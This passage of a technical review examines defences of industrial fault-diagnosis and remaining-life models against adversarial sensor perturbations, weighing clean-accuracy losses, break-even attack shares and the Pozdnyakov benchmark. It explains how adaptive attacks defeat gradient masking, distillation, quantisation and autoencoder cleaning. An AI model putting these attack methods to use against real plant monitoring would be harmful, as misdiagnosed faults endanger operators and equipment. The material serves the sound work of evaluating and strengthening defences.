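No clean-data accuracy is reported for gradient regularisation or distillation, but accuracy under the weakest random noise (ε = 0.015) is a fair substitute, because that noise lowered the unprotected network's accuracy by only one percentage point. At that noise level, accuracy was 0.79 with regularisation and 0.91 with distillation. Distillation mostly masks the gradient, which would explain why it reduces accuracy so little.

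### Why training at one budget looked free

FGSM training at the single budget of ε = 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy, but the resulting network did not withstand attacks at ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.2. The failure at 0.2 is understandable, because the network never trained on changes that large. But a window that differs from the original by at most 0.05 in every reading also differs by at most 0.1, so a network that was robust within 0.1 would have withstood the attacks at 0.05. The training had not produced that robustness, which is why it did not lower clean accuracy.

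FGSM makes this outcome likely because it moves every reading by exactly ε. During training, each reading was either unchanged or 0.1 away from its true value, so the network could learn to handle the two cases almost separately and leave its treatment of genuine windows unchanged. PGD can move a reading by any amount up to 0.1, which makes this shortcut much less effective. PGD training at the same single budget lowered clean accuracy to 0.78.

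Pozdnyakov and colleagues conclude that training against one specific budget need not lower clean accuracy, but that adding variety to the attacks does. Their PGD result doesn't fit this, since training used one budget and clean accuracy fell by 12 points. A better reading of the table is that clean accuracy falls once the training attacks vary enough, in size or shape, to make the network robust.

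Wu and colleagues trained on FGSM samples, and Kundu and colleagues trained on attacks computed in advance at one budget. The small accuracy losses they report deserve the same suspicion.

The combination with 256 levels, which lost one point of accuracy on clean data, also includes training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, but PGD at ε = 0.3 still cuts its accuracy to 0.42. Even without an attack, random noise of 0.015 standard deviations lowers its accuracy to 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the unprotected network. The combination is therefore three points less accurate when sensors are only slightly noisier than those in the training data.

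With more noise, the PGD-trained networks match or outperform the unprotected ones. Under random shifts of 0.06, the three unprotected networks scored between 0.54 and 0.76, while the PGD-trained ones stayed at 0.76 or 0.77. The 13-point loss therefore applies to a plant whose sensors still behave as they did in the training data. An operator worried only about noise could instead train on noisy data, which takes less computation, but the benchmark does not include a network trained this way.

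### Smaller losses on other data

Most other studies report smaller losses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, trained a network to detect falsified measurements in a simulated power grid. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, which roughly tripled the number of errors.

*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) studies electricity demand forecasting, a regression task like RUL prediction, when an attacker makes some of the input data unavailable. Adversarial training worsened the clean error by 1.0% and generally cut the error under attack by more than half. Training on a stronger attack increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy further. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024) reports clean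 accuracies of 96.98% and 95.88% after adversarial training for two networks that monitor structures for damage. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the training can't have lowered it by more than about three and four points respectively.

A few studies found no loss of accuracy on clean data. The wind-turbine LSTM of Tusher and colleagues was as accurate after adversarial training as before. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), which tested detectors of false data in vehicle networks, the highest clean accuracy was among the adversarially trained detectors. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), PGD training lowered the clean error of most of the five architectures tested on one wind-turbine dataset, but it had no consistent effect across all four datasets.

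Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy because it is also a form of data augmentation. If the original network had overfitted a small training set, adversarial training can help on new data by discouraging reliance on accidental details. The distance between the classes probably matters more. If every fault shifts some reading by several standard deviations, a network can ignore changes of 0.3 standard deviations without losing accuracy. Some of the 28 faults in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark are barely visible, so ignoring small changes may reduce accuracy there.

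The loss of clean accuracy seems to be toward the high end for RUL prediction on C-MAPSS, judging by the retrained networks in *DODEM*. Using a second substitute model to craft the training attacks reduced their clean error somewhat, but it remained higher than with standard training.

### How common attacks must be to justify the loss

Let c be the clean accuracy that a defence loses, g the accuracy it gains on attacked windows, and p the share of windows under attack. The defended network makes fewer mistakes overall when

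p · g > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (c + g).

For PGD training on the temporal convolutional network, c is 0.13. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3, the network's accuracy is 0.29 without the defence and 0.73 with it, so g is 0.44. The break-even share is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.44), or about 23%, so the defence improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than that share of all windows. At ε = 0.03 the break-even share rises to 30%, because the defence recovers less accuracy against a weaker attack.

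The combination with 256 levels breaks even when 7% of inputs are attacked, under the same attack at ε = 0.3, or about 19% if it loses three points of clean accuracy instead of one. For RUL, the random omissions of Zhou and colleagues raised their standard network's error by 5.7 cycles on clean data and lowered it by 23.6 cycles under attack at ε = 0.02, so they also break even at about 19%.

By this formula, the defences seem not to be worthwhile, because no plant is likely to spend a fifth of its operating life under attack. But the formula treats p as fixed, when the attacker chooses it and has more reason to try if the network is easy to mislead. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is clearly false in maintenance.

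### When errors do not cost the same

Suppose a mistake on an attacked window costs r times as much as one on a clean window. The break-even share becomes

p = c / (c + r · g).

If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an error on clean data (r = 10), PGD training breaks even when 2.9% of windows are attacked, compared with 23% when the two errors cost the same. Arunkumar and colleagues assume costs that give r = 250 if the attack causes only missed failures and all the clean errors are unnecessary repairs. The break-even share is then 0.12%, or about one window in 850. Errors caused by an attack can also cost less than clean errors. In Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's experiment, the attack on the random forest mainly produced false alarms. If the defended network's clean errors are missed faults that cost ten times as much as those alarms, attackers would have to alter 75% of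 windows before the defence was worthwhile.

For RUL, the usual way to weight errors is a score that NASA introduced with the C-MAPSS data. *Learning representations with end-to-end models for improved remaining useful life prognostics* (2021) gives it as a sum over all predictions, where d is the predicted life minus the true life:

s = exp(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0,

s = exp(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0.

A lower score is better. A prediction that is 20 cycles too high, so that the repair comes late, adds 6.4 to the score, while one that is 20 cycles too low adds 3.7. The score penalizes late predictions more because, as *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) notes, they can lead to a failure in flight. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena reviewed 40 publications that used the data and found that ten used this score, more than used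 any other measure.

The score depends much more on the size of an error than on its direction. At 20 cycles, the penalty for a late prediction is less than twice that for an equally early one, and it would be 250 times as large only at an error of about 240 cycles. A single prediction that is 100 cycles too high adds a penalty of about 22,000, as much as 3,400 predictions that are each 20 cycles too high.

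This favours defences against large errors. Suppose a standard model overestimates by 6 cycles on clean data and by 40 under attack, while a robust model overestimates by 7 in both cases. The break-even share depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Extra cost on clean data | Saving under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 33 | 2.9% |
| Squared error | 13 | 1,551 | 0.8% |
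| NASA score | 0.19 | 52.6 | 0.4% |

The example assumes that the clean loss is the same for every engine. A model that responds less to its inputs will tend to predict closer to the average, overestimating the remaining life of worn engines and underestimating that of new ones. In the discussion of perturbation budgets, an attacker could make the windows of two engines identical, although one had 10 cycles left and the other 120. A model that predicts 65 for both is 55 cycles too high for the first, a penalty of 244, and 55 too low for the second, a penalty of 68. Predicting about 56 would minimise the total penalty, but training on squared error moves the prediction towards the midpoint of 65. A robust RUL model should therefore probably be trained on an asymmetric loss, or its clean errors will be worst on the engines that most need repair.

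### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict because of the data itself. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the idea, many features that are each only weakly related to the label can together make a classifier very accurate, but a robust classifier has to ignore them.

A similar example for a machine has one strong reading and 1,664 weak ones. The strong reading is +1 when the machine is healthy and −1 when it is faulty, but it is wrong in 10% of windows. Each weak reading averages +0.05 for a healthy machine and −0.05 for a faulty one, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A weak reading is nearly useless alone, but a classifier that uses the mean of all of them is right 98% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift every weak reading of a healthy machine to average −0.05, as if it were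 faulty, and do the reverse for a faulty machine. That classifier is then right only 2% of the time. The same attack moves the strong reading only from 1 to 0.9, which is still easy to recognise, so a classifier that uses the strong reading alone is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine this accuracy on clean data with robustness to the attack. A classifier that is right on 98% of clean windows must follow the weak readings in at least four fifths of the windows where the strong reading is wrong. The attack creates the same disagreement in the 90% of windows where the strong reading is right, so the classifier follows the weak readings there too and gets at least four fifths of those windows wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 18%. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data's distribution.

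Ilyas and colleagues argued that real data contain such features too, useful for prediction but sensitive to small changes. If so, the trainer can only choose a compromise. TRADES, a widely used training method by Zhang and colleagues, makes that choice explicit. As *SORA* (2026) sets it out, TRADES minimises the average of

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of D( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which measures how far the attacked probabilities q differ from the clean ones p. The first term rewards accuracy on clean data and the second rewards stability. The recommended β for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, is 6. If an attack moves the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 and there are two classes, the first term is 0.11 and the second 1.36. At that setting, stability dominates the loss by a factor of 13.

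The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the true label, so when the model misdiagnoses a clean window, that term does not push its prediction on the attacked window towards the right answer. A version for predicting remaining useful life (RUL) could replace the divergence with the squared difference between the clean and attacked predictions.

Critics of the trade-off reply that the accuracy loss seen in practice comes from how models are trained. One proposed remedy is more data. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large unlabelled dataset, and the robust network trains on attacked copies of that data with those labels. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says such methods have improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Plants have plenty of unlabelled data, but almost all of it shows healthy machines, as in the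 wind-turbine records of Tusher and colleagues, so extra records would add few examples near the boundary between healthy and faulty. A simulator such as Tennessee Eastman can generate faulty runs as well, so repeating the PGD training with ten times as many simulated runs would be an easy way to test whether more data reduces the loss.

Nakkiran attributes the loss of accuracy to models that are too simple. A robust boundary may need a more complex function than an accurate one, in which case a larger network should lose less. The benchmark provides little evidence for this. The multilayer network has 23 times as many weights as the temporal convolutional network, but PGD training lowered its accuracy from 0.89 to about 0.77, almost the same loss as the smaller network's. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

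Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on clean data was still disputed in 2026. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) also tries to reconcile robustness with clean accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one network correctly classified 92.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 43.5% under the largest attack budget. Giving clean images more weight in training raised both figures, to 92.8% and 44.9%. The same change to a larger network raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy under the largest budget from 48.3% to 46.6%. Some of the loss in clean accuracy is evidently avoidable, but nobody has shown that all of it is.

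*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on a proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty, which roughly measures how much data lies within ε of a boundary between classes. If the classes are well separated, a boundary can run through the empty space between them without the penalty reducing accuracy. Images of cars and cats may well be separated like this. However, a machine that wears out gradually passes through every state between healthy and faulty, so some windows of its sensor data will always lie close to the boundary.

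### When the small change is a real fault

Robust training makes a model insensitive to small changes in its input, so, like diffusion purification, it may hide early faults. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a study of models that predict machine health, defines robustness as a limit on how much a disturbance to the input can change the output. This definition does not distinguish a disturbance added by an attacker from one caused by a cracked bearing.

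*ABIGX* (2023), which explains the diagnoses of fault detectors, points out that explaining a fault and attacking a fault classifier are closely related searches. To find which sensors reveal a fault, an engineer looks for a change that would make the faulty sample look normal. An attacker looks for the same thing to hide the fault, but needs the change to be small. Earlier faults require smaller changes, so they are easier to hide.

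By the midpoint argument, no model can reliably tell a faulty window from a healthy one under attack until the fault has moved some reading by more than 2ε. In the earlier example, a sensor drifts by three standard deviations over an engine's last 125 cycles. If we ignore noise, a model with guaranteed robustness at ε = 0.05 cannot distinguish the fault from the healthy state until the drift exceeds 0.1, which takes just over four cycles. At ε = 0.3, the delay is 25 cycles, a fifth of the time available for planning the repair.

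The delay could be longer when operating conditions vary. Ramasso and Saxena note that C-MAPSS data is very noisy and that operating conditions mask the effects of faults. If changes in altitude and speed move a sensor's reading ten times as far as wear does, and the researcher scales the readings by their full range, ε = 0.1 is as large as the entire effect of wear. Scaling the readings separately for each operating condition would avoid this.

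Control engineers face the same trade-off when they make fault detectors more robust. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) concerns aircraft sensors whose readings change with the wind as well as with faults. Tuning its detector to attribute more of each change to wind reduces false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive to faults. A second version also uses known physical limits. Making that version more robust to wind reduced its sensitivity only to small faults and increased its sensitivity to larger ones.

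Their usual remedy is to demand both properties at once. *A Novel Observer-Centric Approach for Detecting Faults in Islanded AC Microgrids* (2022) writes them as two conditions on the alarm signal r:

‖r_w‖ ≤ α‖w‖ for every disturbance w, and ‖r_f‖ ≥ β‖f‖ for every fault f.

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small disturbances in its input, but it doesn't set a minimum sensitivity to each fault. The loss on clean data rewards recognising faults only on average, so training can produce a network that misses a faint fault if this improves its results enough elsewhere. Developers could add a minimum sensitivity for each fault. This would work best where faults look different from disturbances, for example where the fault occupies a known band of frequencies, as in *Robust Multivariate Detection and Estimation with Fault Frequency Content Information* (2023). A minimum sensitivity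 can't work against an attacker who imitates the fault within the perturbation budget.

A direct test would compare each fault's detection rate with and without the defence, but Pozdnyakov and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If the 28 faults are equally common, each makes up at most 3.6% of the windows, so losing 13 points is equivalent to never recognising about four of them. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (Li and Shao, 2021) follows a common practice of excluding faults 3, 9 and 15, because they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the readings. Those three could account for most of the unprotected network's errors, in which case the additional losses would fall on faults that the network could recognise without the defence.

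Image research suggests that the loss of clean accuracy is uneven across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training raised the clean error much more for cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, than for cars and ships. Cars ended with a clean error of only 6.1%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that gaps between classes widened, even when each class had the same number of training images. In a plant, the classes that are hard to tell apart would often be a healthy machine and one with an early fault.

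Li and Shao's own experiment shows that an average can hide such a loss, although it concerns compression and involves no attack. They trained 18 separate detectors on the Tennessee Eastman data, one for each fault type and one for the normal state, then compressed them by giving similar weights the same value. Average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. But if the 18 states are equally common, a detector that always outputs "no" is right 17 times out of 18, or 94.4% of the time. Two detectors scored exactly 94.4% before compression and ten did afterwards, including one that had scored 99.8%, so eight more detectors had apparently stopped detecting anything.

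For image classifiers, *DAFA* (2024) proposes shifting the boundary between a hard class and its nearest neighbours in favour of the hard class. For an early fault, that means more false alarms on healthy machines. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs of false alarms and missed faults. The benchmark's code is public and its simulated runs move gradually from normal to faulty operation, so researchers could measure how much later each defended network recognises each fault at the same false-alarm rate.

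### The cost in training time

Adversarial training also takes longer. In the power-grid study, Li and colleagues trained the defended network in about 650 seconds and the ordinary one in about 10, on the same computer with a consumer graphics card. That is about 65 times as long, whereas training with ten PGD steps should take only about twelve times as long. Their attack repeats until it fools the network or reaches a limit, and after each step it adjusts the false data to satisfy the grid's physical equations. They attribute much of the extra time to this adjustment, which a maintenance model needs only if the trainer wants physically consistent attacks.

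Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is impractical for large power systems. Their result is from 2021, and the objection is weak for most maintenance models anyway. Eleven minutes is a short time to train a model that will run for months, and even a network that normally takes an hour would finish in under three days. FGSM training is much faster, taking about three times as long as ordinary training, but it produced the misleadingly good trade-off between robustness and accuracy at ε = 0.1.

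Finding good settings will probably take longer than any single training run. A trainer has to choose the attack, the range of budgets and the weight on attacked data, and can measure clean accuracy only once the network is trained. Twenty trials with ten-step PGD take as much computation as 240 ordinary training runs, and the operator may have to repeat some trials whenever new sensors or operating conditions change the data.

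## Whether the defences hold against an attacker who knows them

The break-even shares above depend on each defence's accuracy under attack. Researchers can easily overestimate that accuracy if they test with an attack that isn't adapted to the defence. If the defence fails once an attacker learns how it works, the operator has given up clean accuracy without gaining protection from that attacker.

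### What an adaptive attack requires

In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the defence as part of the model. If a cleaning step g comes before the model f, the attacker follows the gradient of ℓ(f(g(x)), y) instead of ℓ(f(x), y). Take the earlier example of two thermometers, with readings a and b, which the cleaning step averages. Suppose the model's output is 0.6a − 0.2b. An attacker who considers only the model raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05, which leaves the average, and so the output, unchanged. But after cleaning, the output is 0.4 times the average, so an attacker who differentiates through both steps raises both readings by 0.05 and shifts the output by 0.02. The cleaning step has halved the possible damage from 0.04, but a test using only the first attack would make its protection look perfect.

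Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker applies it when computing the prediction and ignores it when computing the gradient. This works because rounding moves each reading only slightly. An attacker who knows the grid can also leave alone every reading too far from a threshold to change level. In the earlier example with 32 levels, the attacker gets the same effect by altering only 40% of the readings.

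When a defence makes random choices, like the omissions of Zhou and colleagues, the attacker has to average the gradient over enough draws. Suppose the gradient for one reading averages 1, with a standard deviation of 3 between draws. A single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, and an average of 30 draws gives it 97% of the time. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks on image models, includes a version of PGD that averages over draws, but by default it uses only two per step. Two draws would give the right sign 68% of the time in this example, so a tester who keeps the default could make a random defence look stronger than it is.

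The attacker also needs a suitable loss function. If the system has a detector, the loss includes the detector's suspicion score. A system that switches between two models, like *DODEM*, requires two attacks. One evades the detector and misleads the standard model, and the other lets the detector flag the input and misleads the retrained model. The attacker uses whichever works on a given window.

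Even without a detector, the cross-entropy can be a poor guide. With two possible diagnoses, its gradient is

∇ℓ = (1 − p) · ∇(z_wrong − z_true),

where p is the probability of the true state and the z's are the model's scores. The factor 1 − p shows how completely defensive distillation can hide the gradient. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained their distilled networks at a temperature of 100. At that temperature, a network that gives the true state a probability of 0.99 must have scores about 460 apart. Once the temperature returns to 1, 1 − p is about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers stores as zero. FGSM then leaves the window unchanged.

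SecML-Torch's programming tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* uses the scores instead of the probabilities, the remedy mentioned earlier. Its version of PGD maximises z_wrong − z_true and tracks the size of the gradient so that a tester can see when it has vanished.

A cap on an RUL model's output can leave an attacker with no gradient to follow, as saturated probabilities can in a classifier. If a model limits its predictions to 125 cycles, the gradient is zero for every engine whose raw estimate is above 125. An attacker who wants to lower that estimate can avoid this by computing the gradient before the cap.

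### What image researchers learned

Researchers working on image classifiers developed these methods by breaking one another's defences. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one classifier from 95% to under 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner used a loss based on the network's scores to attack distilled networks, and succeeded every time.

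MagNet cleans each input with an autoencoder and rejects inputs that look unlike clean data. Its designers, Meng and Chen, assumed that the attacker would not know the autoencoder's weights. Carlini and Wagner got around this secrecy by training similar autoencoders of their own and computing inputs that misled the classifier even when those autoencoders defended it. The same inputs also defeated MagNet, with only slightly larger changes than an undefended model required. The autoencoder in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark follows MagNet's design.

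In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of them completely and one partly. They also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random changes cause errors that gradient attacks fail to find.
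- A larger budget does not increase the damage.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.

None of these can happen when an attack finds the worst case, because an attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget could always copy a weaker attacker.

Researchers soon began to report adaptive tests of their own defences, but many were too weak. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences, most of which had already passed an adaptive test by their designers. They concluded that an attack has to be designed for the particular defence and that no fixed recipe is enough.

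Fixed recipes are still useful as a minimum. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in the same year to remove the choices that had let testers run weak attacks by mistake. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, and a random search that uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses the loss

−(z_true − z_best other) / (z_highest − z_third highest).

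One of AutoAttack's four attacks maximises a ratio of differences between the model's class scores. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this ratio, so the scaling that protects a distilled network from FGSM doesn't protect it from this attack. AutoAttack counts an input as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. For all but one, they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A well-known image classifier trained with PGD lost only about three points.

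The usual standard in image research is now to test a defence with AutoAttack or something at least as strong, then with an attack designed for that defence. Testers could apply the same standard to a fault classifier with little extra work, but they would have to adapt the attacks for an RUL model because it has no class scores.

### The benchmark, attack by attack

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested every defence against six attacks, enough to check for several of these signs. The table gives the accuracy of their temporal convolutional network at ε = 0.3. "Transfer" is FGSM computed on a substitute network, and the combination is FGSM training with 256-level quantisation.

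| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Transfer | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| PGD training | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Quantisation, 32 levels | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
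| Distillation | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The lowest figure in each row is the best available estimate of accuracy against a knowledgeable attacker, but it is still too high. If two attacks each leave 75% of windows correct but cause errors on different windows, an attacker who tries both could reduce accuracy to 50%.

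Distillation shows the clearest signs of gradient masking. Shifting every reading up or down at random lowers accuracy to 0.42, while an FGSM shift of the same size, which should do more damage, leaves it at 0.87. The transfer attack gets around the masking even with a small budget, reducing accuracy to 0.52 at ε = 0.015, compared with 0.89 under white-box FGSM. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe distillation as a gradient-masking technique and note that other threats remain, but their description of "good protection" against FGSM and PGD is too favourable, because an attacker who knows about the distillation would change the loss.

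The combination resists FGSM because it was trained on FGSM examples. Pozdnyakov and colleagues say that it protects against most attacks, "except for PGD adversarial examples with large ε values". But PGD lowers its accuracy to 0.58 at ε = 0.09, which is below the 0.1 used in training. On the multilayer network, the combination has an accuracy of 0.84 under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3 but only 0.52 under the transfer attack, and its accuracy under FGSM rises slightly when the budget grows from 0.03 to 0.09. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, it scores 0.44 on that network, no better than the 0.46 with no defence.

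At ε = 0.3, every white-box attack hurts the network trained with gradient regularisation more than the undefended one. At ε = 0.03, however, the regularised network's lowest score is 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 for PGD training. This is consistent with how the penalty works, as it flattens the loss only close to the training data. The benefit also depends on the type of network, with a lowest score at ε = 0.03 of 0.72 for the GRU and 0.51 for the multilayer network.

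Only PGD training shows none of the signs. Random noise does the least damage, the transfer attack is no stronger than the white-box attacks, and larger budgets do slightly more harm. The other two networks give much the same ranking at ε = 0.3:

| Defence | Lowest accuracy across the three networks |
|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Combination | 0.39 to 0.44 |
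| Quantisation | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| Distillation | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| None | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.05 to 0.18 |

PGD training is still not proven safe. The temporal convolutional network falls only from 0.77 on clean data to 0.72 at ε = 0.3, a very small loss for such a large budget. This is probably because training had already left the network unable to detect faint faults, and the faults it still recognises move some readings by several standard deviations. Weak attacks would also give this result. Raising the budget until accuracy collapses would help distinguish between these explanations, but the benchmark stops at 0.3.

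The attacks may be unreliable. PGD leaves the undefended multilayer network at 0.46 for every budget from 0.09 to 0.3, while the transfer attack lowers it to 0.31. These are signs of gradient masking, even though the network has no defence. It has by far the most weights of the three networks and trained for 20 epochs, compared with ten for the temporal convolutional network and five for the GRU, so it may have become so confident that its gradient vanishes on many windows. The GRU, which trained for the shortest time, falls to 0.14 under PGD.

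The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results for the undefended multilayer network are also identical at all 11 budgets in the paper's tables, although the two attacks work differently. This is probably a copying error, which would leave one of the two attacks without a baseline on that network.

### Whether the attacks passed through each defence

The released code gives some evidence that the attacks targeted the diagnosis model and not the defended system. In the example that accompanies AIRI's *FDD Defense*, the benchmark's software library, the user creates both the attack and the defence from the same diagnosis model, then measures accuracy with both in place.

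This need not matter for defences that only retrain the network, as long as the attack uses the new weights, and the results suggest that it does. FGSM left the distilled network at 0.87, but if it had been computed on the original network, it would probably have done about as much damage as the transfer attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack hurt the regularised network more than the original, which would be unlikely if it had targeted the original. The results for PGD training therefore probably also come from attacks on the retrained network.

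The autoencoder is a separate step in front of the network, and the attacks seem to have targeted only the network. Under DeepFool, the defended temporal convolutional network scores 0.75 whether ε is 0.015 or 0.3. If DeepFool had targeted the whole system, it would have continued until that system gave a wrong diagnosis, and an ε 20 times as large would surely have allowed more wrong diagnoses. Instead, it seems to have stopped at the smallest change that made the network alone give a wrong diagnosis, and the autoencoder then removed that change.

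The autoencoder's robustness is therefore at most its lowest score of 0.53, and could be much lower. Testing it against an attacker who knows the defence would be easy, because it uses linear layers and has an ordinary gradient. Until someone does, the benchmark doesn't support the claim by Pozdnyakov and colleagues that the autoencoder is a universal defence.

The same explanation fits quantisation. Accuracy is 0.81 under DeepFool and 0.71 under Carlini-Wagner, two attacks designed to find small changes, because rounding erases many of those changes. FGSM uses the whole budget and reduces accuracy to 0.29. If the attacks were computed on the network alone, rounding never hid the gradient from them, and accuracy stayed high because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stopped before their changes were large enough to survive rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding would make slightly larger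 changes.

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that rounding an image network's internal signals removed small disturbances but amplified those above a certain size. In the benchmark, quantisation rounds the inputs instead, but a similar effect may explain why it made the multilayer network less accurate under large attacks (0.19 compared with 0.46 under FGSM at ε = 0.3).

### How other studies tested their defences

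The table compares the tests in the main studies of defences for machinery. A dash means that the question does not apply.

| Study and defence | Was the attack recomputed on the defended model? | Did it target the cleaning step or detector? | Budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues, retrained networks | Probably | – | 20, up to 0.3 standard deviations |
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues, autoencoder and quantisation | Probably, but only on the network | Apparently not | The same 20 |
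| Kundu and colleagues, approximate training | Apparently not | – | 0.3, and up to 1.3 for the GRU |
| Krishan and colleagues, data augmentation | Apparently not | – | Several |
| Wu and colleagues, federated training | No attack, only random noise | – | – |
| Tusher and colleagues, autoencoder and adversarial training | No, fixed falsifications | No | Three intensities |
| University of Patras, diffusion with a digital twin | In a small extra test | Yes, in that test | 1% to 3% of range |
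| *DODEM*, detector and two models | No | No | 0.1 |
| Gungor and colleagues, stacking | On each network separately | – | 0.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, random omissions | Yes | Yes, but without averaging over the omissions | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, sensor cross-checks | Yes | Yes | Varying numbers of sensors |

Most of the strongest claims come from studies that tested their defences least rigorously. *DODEM* and Kundu and colleagues report very large gains, apparently without attacking the finished system. Zhou and colleagues attacked both the autoencoder and the predictor. Their results look worse partly because this test was harder, so an operator who compared only the headline figures would choose the wrong defence.

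The stacking results of Gungor and colleagues could be better or worse against an attacker who knows the defence. An attack on the final prediction has to cause errors in all the networks through a single altered window, but it can concentrate on the networks that most affect the meta-learner's output.

Attacking the Patras purifier properly would take more work, because the attacker has to differentiate through the encoder, the denoising step, the decoder and the adjustment that enforces the physical limits. That adjustment already follows the gradient of the penalty, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which are easy to compute because the penalty is a sum of squares. The small loss of accuracy in the researchers' own test is encouraging, but a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

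Even a correct attack may test a defence too narrowly. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* reports that its adversarial training protects efficiently against an attacker who alters a single variable. That protection alone would not be enough against an attacker who knew about it and altered two variables, or changed all of them slightly.

### Can a secret approximation protect the model?

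Kundu and colleagues attribute the success of approximate adversarial training partly to the attacker not knowing about the weight approximation. This gives no protection against a white-box attacker, who knows the final weights. Kundu and colleagues' transfer tests on undefended networks suggest that it would barely hinder an attacker without those weights either. PGD with restarts, computed on the CNN, raised the GRU's RMSE to 40.11 cycles, compared with 40.56 when computed on the GRU itself. Across all 12 pairings of source and target, the transferred attack added between 57% and 101% as much error as the direct one. An attacker who knows everything except the approximation should be hindered even less, because an approximation that keeps the model accurate presumably stays close to the original, whereas a CNN and a GRU have entirely different structures and weights.

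The defence results support the same conclusion. Ordinary adversarial training uses no approximation, yet under PGD with restarts its results were within a fifth of a cycle of the approximate version's for every network. So the approximation made almost no difference to the results, even if the attacks ignored it completely.

Kundu and colleagues also argue that their defence should work against the momentum iterative method (MIM), because PGD did more damage than MIM to undefended networks. That would follow only if PGD were also the stronger attack on the defended networks, and a defence can change how attacks rank. In the benchmark, PGD is the second most damaging attack on the undefended temporal convolutional network but one of the two weakest on the distilled version.

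The approximately trained GRU had a lower error under FGSM at ε = 1.3 than on clean inputs, which is another reason for doubt. A fair test would compute PGD on the final weights with several restarts and raise the budget until the predictions became useless. Kundu and colleagues say they plan to test the method against stronger attacks.

### An attacker who responds to the alarm thresholds

In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos made the attacker's response part of the design. Their simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant has five critical sensors, which measure the reactor's pressure, temperature and level and the levels in the stripper and separator. Each sensor has a detector of the kind described earlier, which predicts the sensor's reading from 36 other sensors and nine control signals.

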